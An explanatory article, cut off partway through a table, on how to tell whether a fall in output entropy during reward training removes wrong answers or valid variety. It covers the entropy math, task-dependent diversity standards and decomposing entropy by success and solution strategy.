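# How to tell harmful mode collapse from wanted sharpening when reward training lowers output entropy

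## What output entropy measures and why reward training lowers it

Language models usually become less varied when developers train them to score well. A model that has only been trained on raw text will give many different answers to the same question if sampled twenty times. After *reward optimisation* (training that raises the probability of outputs that score highly with a metric, a learned preference model or an automatic checker), the twenty answers tend to look alike. Developers often want this, because the lost answers were wrong. But training can also remove good answers, and sometimes the score rises while the text gets worse to read. Researchers mostly track the change with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, and a fall in entropy looks the same on a training chart in all of these cases.

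### Entropy over whole answers

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for a given prompt the model defines a probability distribution over complete outputs. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) describe the model this way in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, and like most people who work on reward training, they call the distribution the *policy*.

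Take a prompt that asks for a prime number between 20 and 30, and suppose the policy puts probability 0.5 on 23, 0.3 on 29 and 0.2 on 27. The correct answers are 23 and 29; 27 is three times nine. Entropy is the average surprise of an answer drawn from the policy, where the surprise of an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability:

$$H = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

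H would be 0 if one answer had all the probability, and ln 3, about 1.10, if each of the three answers had a third. The exponential of H gives an effective number of answers. Here $e^{1.03}$ is about 2.8, so the policy is roughly as spread out as an even choice among 2.8 answers.

Training might produce a policy that puts 0.625 on 23 and 0.375 on 29, and is always right. It might instead produce one that puts 0.625 on 23 and 0.375 on 27. This second policy no longer gives the correct answer 29 and is wrong 37.5% of the time. Both policies have an entropy of 0.66, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which answers are correct.

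### The figure in the training log

A calculation over whole answers gives *sequence entropy*. Real outputs can run to thousands of tokens, which makes far too many possible texts to add up, so training software usually logs *token entropy* instead: the uncertainty over the next token, averaged over the positions in sampled outputs. The chain rule for entropy connects the two. For a prompt x and an output Y with tokens $Y_1, Y_2, \ldots$,

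$$H(Y \mid x) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\,[\,H(Y_t \mid Y_{<t}, x)\,]$$

Sequence entropy is a sum over steps, as *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) stresses, so the average per token leaves out the effect of length. Suppose a model's replies are 10 tokens long with an average token entropy of 0.3, and after training they are 100 tokens long with an average of 0.2. The logged average falls by a third, but sequence entropy rises from 3 to 20. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) interprets the exponential of sequence entropy as the effective number of plausible full outputs. In this example, that number rises from about 20 to nearly half a billion, though many of those outputs may be rewordings of each other.

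The logged token entropy can also rise while the entropy of final answers falls. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found this in some reasoning models after reward training. *Peakiness*, meaning how much probability is on the most likely tokens, has the same weakness because it is also measured at each token.

### How reinforcement concentrates the policy

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining fits it to a large body of text by next-token prediction and yields the *base model*. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on examples of the desired behaviour. The model is then trained on judgements of its own outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, collecting written demonstrations for the supervised stage and then human rankings of model outputs.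 In this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the human comparisons, and its prediction serves as the reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can instead compute a *verifiable reward* by running a unit test or matching the final answer against the known one. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) makes the same distinction between a learned judge and a program. The model from which reward training starts is the *reference model*. Many recipes include a *KL penalty*, a term in the objective that penalizes the policy (the model being trained) for moving away from the reference model.

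The reinforcement step is short. The model samples some outputs for a prompt, the judge scores them, and the update raises the log-probability of outputs that beat a baseline and lowers that of the rest:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,]$$

J is the expected reward, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability of output y given prompt x, R is the reward for y, and b is the baseline, commonly the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. The difference R − b is the *advantage*. The update averages over the policy's own samples, so it cannot directly reinforce an output the policy never samples.

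Give the prime-number policy a reward of 1 for a prime and 0 otherwise, with the average reward as baseline. That average is 0.8, so 23 and 29 each have an advantage of 0.2 and 27 has one of −0.8. Pushing 27 down is what anyone would want. But 23 also gains on 29, though both earn the same reward, because it comes up more often and so collects more of the upward pushes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for an idealised case with a single choice among outcomes and no sampling noise. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p and advantages a,

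$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

For 23 the product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and for 29 it is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the ratio of 23's probability to 29's grows, and the next update starts from a wider gap. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable when the objective is expected reward, but this example suggests that it may not be fast. As 27 disappears, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages of both primes shrink toward zero, so the drift between them slows greatly. How much good variety a real run loses before then has to be measured.

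Real models choose token by token, and whether entropy rises or falls depends on which tokens the update touches. As Petrenko and colleagues explain, rewarding a token that was already likely sharpens the distribution, while rewarding an unlikely one flattens it. Penalties have the opposite effects. Entropy doesn't have to fall, but it tends to because a decent model's high-probability outputs are more often than not correct. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy collapsed quickly when they trained only on correct samples and stayed high when they trained only on incorrect ones.

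The loss then compounds because each update draws its samples from a policy that earlier updates have already narrowed, as *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, briefly notes. A correct but unusual approach that no longer appears in the samples cannot earn a reward, which is what researchers mean when they say that falling entropy hurts *exploration*. Hao and colleagues describe a second problem, which affects the popular algorithms that score each answer against a group of answers to the same prompt. If all the answers in the group are alike, the advantages carry little information and learning stalls.

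Theory predicts the direction of the entropy change better than its size. A widely used formula predicts the change in token entropy from the covariance between log-probabilities and advantages. In Hao and colleagues' tests, its predictions barely correlated with the actual changes, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports weak correlations, perhaps because the derivation assumes a simpler optimiser than the one in use. The formula in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) got the direction right in 95.5% of the checkpoint-to-checkpoint changes examined, excluding failed runs, but it takes the change in the model's raw token scores as given instead of predicting it from the advantages.

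### Sharpening, collapse, fluency and range

*Sharpening* here means concentration of probability on fewer outputs, whether or not that is good. Judging whether it is good requires deciding which outputs are acceptable and which count as different. An output is *acceptable* if it meets the task's standard of correctness or quality. A *mode* is a group of outputs that count as the same for the task, such as one solution strategy or one plot. For most purposes, two proofs by induction with different wording belong to the same mode, and a proof by contradiction belongs to another. *Mode collapse* happens when the model concentrates probability on a few modes and drops other acceptable ones.

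Yu and colleagues turn this into a measurement for mathematics. They keep only the solutions with a correct answer and valid reasoning, sort them by strategy, compute the entropy over strategies and take its exponential. The result is the *effective number of modes*, which equals the plain count when all the strategies are equally likely. They define collapse as training that substantially shrinks this number and suppresses strategies that had a real chance beforehand. Removing wrong answers does not count as collapse, and neither does more uniform wording within one strategy. A suppressed strategy need not reach probability zero, because these models give nearly everything some tiny probability, so the practical issue is whether it will appear in any realistic number of samples. A common related measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, but it can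 stay high while only one strategy survives.

We need two more terms to describe text that people read for its own sake. *Fluency* is how natural and readable a single output is. *Range* is how much acceptable outputs differ across repeated samples or across prompts, so a reader has to compare many outputs to judge it.

A model can improve in one of these respects and get worse in another. In the good case, it becomes both more confident and more often correct. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through reward training and found that the early fall in entropy went with less unwanted variety: fewer badly formatted answers, less garbled or repetitive text, and less mixing of languages.

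A model can also become confident in a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small models before and after reward training and grouped them by final answer. Entropy over answers fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never solved, where the trained model often concentrated on a wrong answer. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that the entropy of programs that passed their tests overlapped heavily with that of programs that failed. Training can even increase confidence without any outside information. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses a reward equal to the model's own average log-probability for its output, and to a first approximation every update on that reward lowers entropy. High entropy, meanwhile, may be harmless, because several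 actions can be equally valid at the same step, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

Training can make a model's writing more fluent but less varied, and this is most visible in stories. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, on creative-writing prompts in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* A judge model preferred the fully trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of dissimilar stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests the problem persists partly because the default output looks better and the loss of variety shows only across many outputs.

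A high score does not guarantee fluency either. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, reproduces summaries that an OpenAI model wrote after too much optimisation against a learned model of human preference. The summaries follow one rigid template and contain misspellings such as "postponees", and one ends in "pls halp".

### A borrowed name and a wrong diagnosis

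The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, image generators in which one network produces pictures and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Sinha and colleagues trace the term to the observation that such a generator may cover only a few of the modes in its training data. Conjecture's post applied the term to text-davinci-002, an instruction-following OpenAI model, after comparing it with an older base model, davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same noncommittal reply every time, often with more than 99% probability on a token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a small bump at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a pronounced peak at 97.

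Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token distribution, did not restore the variety. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. Even after a sentence partway through a reply was rewritten, the continuation could end in the same final sentence, word for word.

The post's original title named RLHF as the cause. A correction was added at the top after it emerged that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports that the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and highly scored model samples, and that only its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Human ratings still influenced text-davinci-002 because they were used to select training examples, but its training included no policy-gradient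 step.

A follow-up test in 2023 compared the two models with each other and with code-davinci-002, the actual base model of both. The peak at 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, and the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the others across the prompts. The results showed no special role for human-feedback training. However, the test was small and mostly measured entropy over a single number, and critics replied that a model can keep its token entropy high and still end every story the same way.

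Karouzos and colleagues have since made a much larger comparison using Olmo 3, which comes with a saved model from each training stage. They measured the average distance in meaning between 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. In the line trained on the reasoning traces of two teacher models, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the final reward stage restored 4 points. In the line trained on broader data, supervised fine-tuning removed 38%, preference tuning removed another 23 points, and the reward stage removed 5 more. The second line started from the first line's fine-tuned model, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. Models that went straight from the base model to reward training kept 93% of the diversity on average. The two full lines ended with 38% and 34% of the original diversity, too close to tell from the finished models alone which stage had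 narrowed the outputs most.

To judge a model whose output entropy fell during reward training, one has to ask what variety the task needs, what kind of variety training removed, and whether the reward caused the improvement that came with the reduced variety.

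## Deciding how much variety a task calls for

An evaluator should write down which differences between outputs matter to users before measuring anything, because almost any result can be called a success if the evaluator decides this after seeing the results. Suppose a model answers an algebra problem twenty times before reward training and twenty times after. All the answers are correct, but the first set uses three methods and the second uses only one. Someone who only needs the answer has lost nothing, but a teacher who wanted to show a class several methods has lost most of what the model offered.

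### Eight kinds of task

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts into eight categories by what would make two responses meaningfully different to a user. Two responses count as the same if someone who has read one would find the other redundant.

| Kind of task | Example | Difference that counts |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
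| Several correct answers | Name any Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary six-sided die | A different option |
| Problem with one correct answer | Count the divisors of 196 | A different method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | A different solution or method |
| Factual explanation | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | A different factual perspective |
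| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Different creative elements, such as tone, genre, theme or structure |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | A different viewpoint |

The rows run roughly from responses a program could fully check, at the top, to those it could not check at all. A small change of wording can move a prompt from one row to another, as the two questions about Spanish-speaking countries show. In mathematics, only the method may vary, not the final answer. To solve $2^8 = 4^x$, one can rewrite 4 as $2^2$ and compare exponents, or take logarithms of both sides. Jain and colleagues count these as different methods, though both give x = 4.

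To measure variety, they show a language model each pair of responses with the definition for that category and ask whether the two are equivalent. They then link the equivalent pairs and count the separate groups. This gives a plain count of the modes in the sample, not the effective number of modes. The linking tends to understate variety, because if story A resembles story B and B resembles C, all three form one group even if A and C have little in common.

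GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, varied more on questions with one correct answer than on creative writing or advice, which call for more variety. In five responses per prompt at a sampling temperature of 1, it gave an average of 2.11 different answers to the single-answer questions, compared with 1.40 for creative writing and 1.19 for advice. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with 2.55, 1.87 and 1.40, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet varied little on any of these tasks. Nearly all the single-answer questions came from a test set designed to be hard, so the models were probably guessing. A diversity score averaged over all tasks would count those guesses as useful variety.

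In some small training experiments that used the same count, further preference training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, did not always reduce the number of different responses and sometimes raised it. This was mildly surprising because such training usually lowers token entropy. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiments could not detect any variety lost before the further training began.

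### How far people agree on what is different

Jain and colleagues checked their definitions of a meaningful difference against the judgement of 22 professional data annotators. Each labelled the same 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different", with 15 pairs from each of seven categories. The researchers excluded mathematics because several annotators could not follow the solutions. Eleven annotators decided for themselves what counted as a meaningful difference, and the other eleven saw the definition for each category. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90, so the definitions mostly capture distinctions that people draw unprompted.

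Agreement was measured as the share of labels that match the majority. Among the annotators who had no definitions, it was 0.99 for questions with one correct answer and for those with several, 0.92 for open-ended problems and for advice, 0.87 for random choices, and 0.85 for factual explanations. It was lowest for creative writing, at 0.74, and even that overstates the agreement, because the share cannot fall below 0.55 when 11 people choose between two options. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.26 for creative writing. It was 0.33 in the group that saw the definition, which is still low.

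In one of the paper's examples, Jain and colleagues present two rhyming four-line love poems as meaningfully different because one is built around spring and the other around the sea. A reader could just as well call them the same sentimental poem with different imagery.

Jain and colleagues also tested how well automatic measures match people's judgments. *Vocabulary diversity* is the proportion of the words in two responses that appear in only one of them. *Embedding diversity* is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors that represent the responses' meanings. They computed each measure's rank correlation with the majority vote of the annotators who had no definitions. A high value means that pairs people called different tended to have higher diversity scores. Over all 105 pairs, the correlation was 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.78 for embeddings. Three language models that judged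 each pair by the category definition reached 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94. A trained classifier that applies one general idea of difference to every task reached only 0.60, so the task-specific definitions probably account for some of the judges' advantage.

The judges' advantage over embedding distance comes mostly from the easy categories. All three judges matched the human majority on every pair for single answers, multiple answers, random choices and advice, though each category had only 15 pairs. For creative writing, embedding distance scored 0.79 and beat two of the three judges, which scored 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87. The overall gap was also smaller when the methods were compared with annotators who had read the definitions, with the judges scoring 0.83 to 0.88 and embeddings 0.80. A task-specific judge is clearly the better choice for evaluating short factual answers. The case for using one on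 stories is much weaker, and it would be sensible to have several people read a sample as well.

### One request with several requirements

Sorting a prompt into one category works best when the prompt has one main requirement. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) starts from four objectives that a response has to serve: factual accuracy, usefulness to the user, fair representation of social groups, and safety. Whether variation between outputs is good or bad depends on the objective. Accuracy and safety mostly favour sameness, while usefulness and fair representation mostly favour variety.

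Dhingra's main example is a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Every response should give the same facts about drug interactions, and none should recommend a dangerous dose, but the treatment options should range over medicines, therapy and other approaches. If reward training made a model more consistent about drug interactions but also led it to stop mentioning treatments other than medicines, the model would become both safer and less useful.

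Even a task with one objective can require sameness at one level and allow variety at another. For example, two programs may differ in syntax and structure as long as they produce the same correct result. In mathematics, Dhingra treats divergent chains of reasoning mainly as a risk, because some of them end in wrong answers, while Jain and colleagues regard different methods as the variety worth having. Much of this disagreement disappears once the evaluator discards invalid solutions, since using several valid methods doesn't reduce accuracy. Whether to vary the method then depends on the user, since a company that has to audit every calculation may want the same one each time, while a student may not.

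A single response can also contain variety. A reply to a contested political question might set out five positions and be nearly identical every time someone asks. An evaluator who counts distinct replies would record a collapse, even though each reader sees all five positions. Dhingra cites earlier work suggesting that current models tend to give consolidated answers of this kind. For questions of opinion, the evaluator has to decide whether variety within a reply is enough. But a user who asks for a story is unlikely to accept a summary of five possible plots instead.

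Dhingra's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It identifies conflicts between objectives and, as Dhingra acknowledges, does not settle them.

### The same narrowing as a gain and a harm

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, measured narrowing on two tasks that call for different verdicts. They use *generative monoculture* to mean that model outputs are less spread out than the human texts from which such models learn. For an attribute h of a text x, such as the sentiment of a review, the condition is

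$$\text{Dispersion}(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{\text{gen}}) < \text{Dispersion}(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{\text{src}})$$

Here $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the distribution of model outputs, $P_{\text{src}}$ is the distribution of human texts, and dispersion can be any suitable measure of spread, such as entropy. An evaluator must specify h before calculating this, and so must say which kind of variety is being measured. The definition does not settle whether the narrowing is bad.

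For the first task, Wu and colleagues took 742 books with ten human reviews each from the book-review site Goodreads. They had several models write up to ten reviews per book and ran a classifier that labels each review as positive or negative. They then counted the books with an average score above 0.95, which with ten labels means every review was positive.

| Writer | Share of books with an average above 0.95 |
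|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, supervised fine-tuning of Llama-2 | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The base model's reviews were close to the human reviewers', while the trained models praised nearly everything. Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF hurts diversity the most. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because Vicuna and Llama-2-chat come from different developers, and Llama-2-chat went through its own supervised stage before RLHF. It does show that something after pretraining removed most of the unfavourable reviews. Llama-2-chat could still write them, and its reviews were overwhelmingly negative when the prompt explicitly asked for a negative review. The loss therefore affects people who ask for a review without saying which verdict they want, and they most need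 to know that a book divided its readers.

The second task was programming. Wu and colleagues chose 100 problems from the easiest level of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, with 20 correct human solutions to each. They sampled GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet until every problem had at least 20 correct solutions from each model. The generated programs were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human submission, and the correct ones ran faster and used less memory than the correct human solutions. Narrowing is a gain on these attributes because users don't need slower programs for the sake of variety.

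The models' correct solutions also used a smaller range of algorithms. A plagiarism detector found no structural overlap among the human solutions to any problem, and extremely high overlap among the models' solutions. The comparison covered only correct programs, so errors cannot explain this. It is less clear whether the overlap does any harm. An easy contest problem may have one sensible algorithm, and a programmer who wants working code loses little by always getting it. Wu and colleagues worry that programmers at many companies will receive nearly the same code and so share its security flaws, which is plausible but which they did not test.

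### Who needs the variety

How much variety a task needs often depends on how many people ask and how many samples each person takes. Someone who asks once needs one good output and doesn't benefit from the model's other possible answers. Someone who samples often, to pick a favourite or to test each attempt, needs different acceptable outputs for the same prompt. When many people ask, each may be content with an output that looks like everyone else's, and the lost variety and shared flaws show only when the outputs are compared.

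In one of the prompts Jain and colleagues used, a parent asks for a single name for a son because several options at once make them anxious. A list of ten names would be a bad response. But if thousands of parents ask, it matters whether the model suggests "Kabir" to all of them.

The table below shows how these distinctions apply to five common tasks. A dagger marks a judgement made for this table rather than taken from a named author.

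| Task | Must stay fixed | May vary | Who needs the variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Meaning, names and numbers† | Wording and word order† | A user who samples often to compare drafts; a user who asks once needs none† |
| Summarisation | Agreement with the source text, and its main points† | Emphasis, order and wording† | A user who samples often to compare drafts; a user who asks once needs none† |
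| Stories | Whatever the prompt specifies, such as length or characters | Plot, setting, genre, tone and point of view | A user who samples often; many users |
| Dialogue | Facts, safety limits and the preferences a user has already expressed | The course of the conversation from one user to another | Many users |
| Code | What the program does when it runs | Syntax, structure and algorithm | A user who samples often and can test each attempt†; many users who would otherwise share flaws |

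Jain and colleagues classify these tasks only loosely. They map translation to two of their categories, questions with several correct answers and creative writing. They put summaries in a broad group of writing tasks that also includes fiction and editing, and map that group to three categories. This mapping doesn't specify what has to stay fixed in a translation or a summary, so those rows are judgements. A sentence usually has many valid translations, but the reader of a train timetable needs only one, while a literary translator might want to see several.

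The story row combines the creative elements that Jain and colleagues list with Dhingra's point that writers who work with the same model tend to produce similar ideas. The dialogue row follows Dhingra, who wants conversations to differ between users but stay consistent for each one. A test that sends the same bare prompt to a model a hundred times leaves out the users' histories, so it cannot show whether the model adapts to different people or is just inconsistent.

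For the code row, the right amount of variety again depends on the user. Jain and colleagues map programming to both closed and open-ended problem solving, where a different method counts as a real difference. A developer who asks for one function and uses the first reply has no use for a second algorithm, but one who can run a hundred attempts against a set of tests may need different algorithms, because attempts that share an approach are likely to fail together.

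### Whose standard, and which category

Someone has to set the standard for variety, and each candidate standard has weaknesses. Wu and colleagues use human writing as the benchmark, but they warn that a model that reproduced its full range could spread toxic or harmful ideas. They also admit that choosing which attributes to measure is subjective. Goodreads reviews show how divided the site's reviewers were, but this does not settle how often a model should write a negative review.

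A learned reward model also sets a standard, often one that nobody chose. Jain and colleagues list pairs of responses that both earned top marks on a task-specific checklist, and their scores from Athene-RM-8B, a reward model trained on human preferences. When a prompt asked for any number between 1 and 100, "42" scored 0.35 and "6" scored −0.25. A riddle whose answer is a map scored 0.92, and a riddle whose answer is footsteps scored 0.07. These are single examples, and small differences in phrasing may account for part of the gap. Still, reward training on such scores would make 42 more likely and 6 less likely, though the task gives no reason to prefer either. An evaluator who has already written down that the number may vary can check for such preferences before training by using the reward model to score outputs that should be equally good.

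The standard for acceptable outputs can itself exclude people. Dhingra cites research in which reward models built for safety penalised non-standard dialects such as African American English. An evaluator who used the same reward model to decide which outputs were acceptable would discard the dialect as low quality and conclude that training had removed nothing of value. The people who define acceptable outputs therefore need to be somewhat independent of the reward being tested.

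Categories also overlap. In the study by Jain and colleagues, two authors independently sorted about 200 of the prompts and disagreed on 11, which they resolved by discussion. Language models did worse. Three commercial models chose the agreed category for 82% to 86% of the full set of prompts, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose it for only 56% and Mistral 7B Instruct for 46%. These errors limit any method that relies on the model to classify a prompt before deciding how much to vary its response, including the sampling technique that Jain and colleagues propose.

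Some overlaps are real ambiguities rather than mistakes. Practical guidance can count as problem solving if the responses offer different, partly checkable solutions, or as advice if they express different views. For such cases, Jain and colleagues suggest picking one applicable category or letting the model behave as it normally would. That works for a sampling tool, but an evaluator who picks one category may miss a loss of variety that would show up only under the other.

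Going through the parts of the response is safer than using a single label. For the question about chronic pain, the evaluator might list drug facts and safe doses as fixed, the choice of treatments as free to vary, and wording as unimportant. The evaluator first discards responses that break the fixed requirements, then measures variety among the rest. For a translated poem, the meaning of each stanza would be fixed and the rhyme free, or the reverse if the client cares more about the sound.

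This does not settle every dispute. One factual prompt asks whether any major country has brought back the death penalty after prohibiting it. One response describes Pakistan, which lifted a moratorium on executions in 2014, and another describes the United States, where executions resumed after a halt in the 1970s. Jain and colleagues present these as different factual perspectives, so a model that always chose Pakistan would count as having lost variety. But someone who asks the question once would be better served by a model that always mentions both countries. By that standard, a model that alternates between the two answers is also defective, and making it more varied across samples would not fix it.

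## Separating removed errors from lost good answers

Once an evaluator has decided which outputs are acceptable, they can calculate how much of a fall in entropy came from wrong answers and how much from good ones. If every output belongs to exactly one group, total entropy divides exactly into uncertainty about which group an output belongs to and uncertainty within each group. Yu and colleagues use this property to separate successes from failures, and then to separate strategies from wordings among the successes.

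### Dividing entropy by success and failure

Let Y be a complete output for a prompt x, and let R be 1 if a checker accepts Y and 0 if it does not. The chain rule gives two ways to write the joint entropy of Y and R:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid r, x)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides splits the surprise of y into the surprise of its verdict and its surprise within the group. Averaging over the policy's outputs, with p as the probability of success, then gives

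$$H(Y \mid x) = H(R \mid x) + p\,H(Y \mid R{=}1, x) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid R{=}0, x)$$

Here $H(R \mid x) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the output will succeed. The rest of the output entropy is the entropy among successes and the entropy among failures, weighted by the probabilities of success and failure.

Suppose a policy succeeds half the time, with four equally likely right answers and eight equally likely wrong ones. The table compares it with two policies that training might produce. The figures are in nats (natural-log units).

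| Policy | Uncertainty about success | Among successes | Among failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69 | 0.5 × ln 8 = 1.04 | 2.43 |
| Success rises to 0.95, all four right answers remain | 0.20 | 0.95 × ln 4 = 1.32 | 0.05 × ln 8 = 0.10 | 1.62 |
| Success stays at 0.5, one right answer remains | 0.69 | 0.5 × ln 1 = 0 | 0.5 × ln 8 = 1.04 | 1.73 |

The two policies have similar total entropy after training, but the one that became reliable and kept every right answer lost slightly more entropy than the one that dropped three right answers and made as many mistakes as before. Treating the larger fall as the worse sign would therefore lead to rejecting the better policy.

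Entropy can also rise as a model improves, because uncertainty about success is greatest when the success rate p is 0.5. If the same policy had started at p = 0.1, training it up to p = 0.5 would have raised its total entropy from 2.34 to 2.43. If p had instead dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, entropy would have fallen to 2.24.

Averaging the surprise of the sampled successful outputs, $-\ln \pi(y \mid x)$, and adding $\ln p$ gives an estimate of the entropy among successes. In the starting policy, each right answer has probability 0.125, so its surprise is 2.08. Adding ln 0.5, which is −0.69, gives 1.39, or ln 4, the entropy of four equally likely answers. The estimate requires enough samples of the outcome in question. A model that is right 95% of the time produces only about three failures in 64 attempts, so the estimate of its entropy among failures will be very uncertain.

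The token entropy in a training log splits more simply:

$$H_{\text{tok}} = p\,H_{\text{tok},+} + (1-p)\,H_{\text{tok},-}$$

Here $H_{\text{tok},+}$ and $H_{\text{tok},-}$ are the averages over successful and failed outputs. The formula has no term for uncertainty about success because it is just an average over the two groups. In the training runs by Yu and colleagues, failed solutions generally had higher token entropy than successful ones, so a rising success rate lowers the logged entropy by itself. For example, if failures average 0.4 and successes 0.2, raising the success rate from 50% to 90% lowers the overall average from 0.30 to 0.22, although neither group has changed.

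### Strategies, wordings and the definition of collapse

The successes need a further split because one proof in ten wordings counts as ten different outputs. There is also a complication in mathematics, where the checker usually reads only the final answer and so accepts some solutions that reach it by invalid reasoning. Yu and colleagues set those aside and work with the rest. If C stands for "correct answer and valid reasoning" and Z for the strategy a solution uses, the chain rule gives

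$$H(Y \mid C, x) = H(Z \mid C, x) + H(Y \mid Z, C, x)$$

This is the variety between strategies plus the average variety of wording within a strategy.

Suppose the four right answers in the earlier example are two wordings of a proof by induction and two wordings of a proof by contradiction. Their entropy of 1.39 consists of 0.69 from the choice of strategy and 0.69 from the choice of wording. Training might keep both proofs but settle on one wording of each, which removes the wording entropy. Or it might drop the proof by contradiction and keep both wordings of the proof by induction, which removes the strategy entropy. Entropy among successes falls to 0.69 in both cases, but a mathematics teacher would mind only the loss of a proof.

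*Correct-solution mode collapse*, the loss of valid strategies that had a real chance before training, depends on this difference. The effective number of strategies at training step t and its *retention*, the ratio to the value before training, are

$$N_t = \exp\big(H(Z \mid C, x)\big), \qquad \text{Ret}_t = \frac{N_t}{N_0}$$

In the example, retention stays at 100% if the model settles on one wording of each proof and falls to 50% if it drops a proof. Removing solutions that were right by luck doesn't change retention, because only valid solutions count. Yu and colleagues don't set a threshold for how far retention must fall to count as collapse, but they ask that one be chosen in advance. They call any smaller fall *contraction*. They reserve *harmful collapse* for cases where the model also solves fewer problems over many attempts or does worse on unfamiliar ones.

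Retention can also mislead because it compares only two counts. A policy that replaced two equally common strategies with two new ones would score 100% despite losing both originals, so an evaluator should also compare the lists of strategies. The split is exact only if the same solution always gets the same strategy label. A judge that labels the same proof inconsistently adds spurious variety between strategies. Yu and colleagues did not estimate the wording part in their experiments, so their figures measure how far strategies contracted but not how much of the total fall in entropy was harmless standardisation.

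### How much of the loss remains among correct outputs

Karouzos and colleagues applied a rougher version of the split to real models. They compared 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages each of the Think line (trained on two teachers' reasoning traces) and the Instruct line (trained on broader data), and six RL-Zero models that went straight to reward training. The 15 tasks covered summarisation, code, mathematics and factual questions, instruction following, stories and contested topics. For most tasks they used 500 prompts and 16 outputs for each, and they counted only the final responses, not the reasoning traces.

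Their main measure, *embedding distance*, is the embedding diversity described earlier, averaged over all pairs of outputs. On six tasks with automatic checks they computed it once over all outputs, $D_a$, and once over the correct outputs only, $D_c$, for prompts with at least two correct ones. The share of the loss that persists among correct outputs is then

$$\text{share} = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

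Unlike the entropy identity, this accounting is inexact. $D_a$ averages over pairs of correct outputs, pairs of wrong outputs and mixed pairs, so the number of errors and their distance from the correct outputs both affect it. But a share near 1 still means that the correct outputs became alike about as much as the whole set did, and a share near 0 means that their similarity to each other hardly changed.

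| Task | Share that Karouzos and colleagues report | Share recalculated from the averages for the finished models |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, instructions with checkable formats | 83% | 91–95% |
| Three mathematics sets | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP, short Python problems | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval, Python functions | Under 10% | About 10% (Instruct) |

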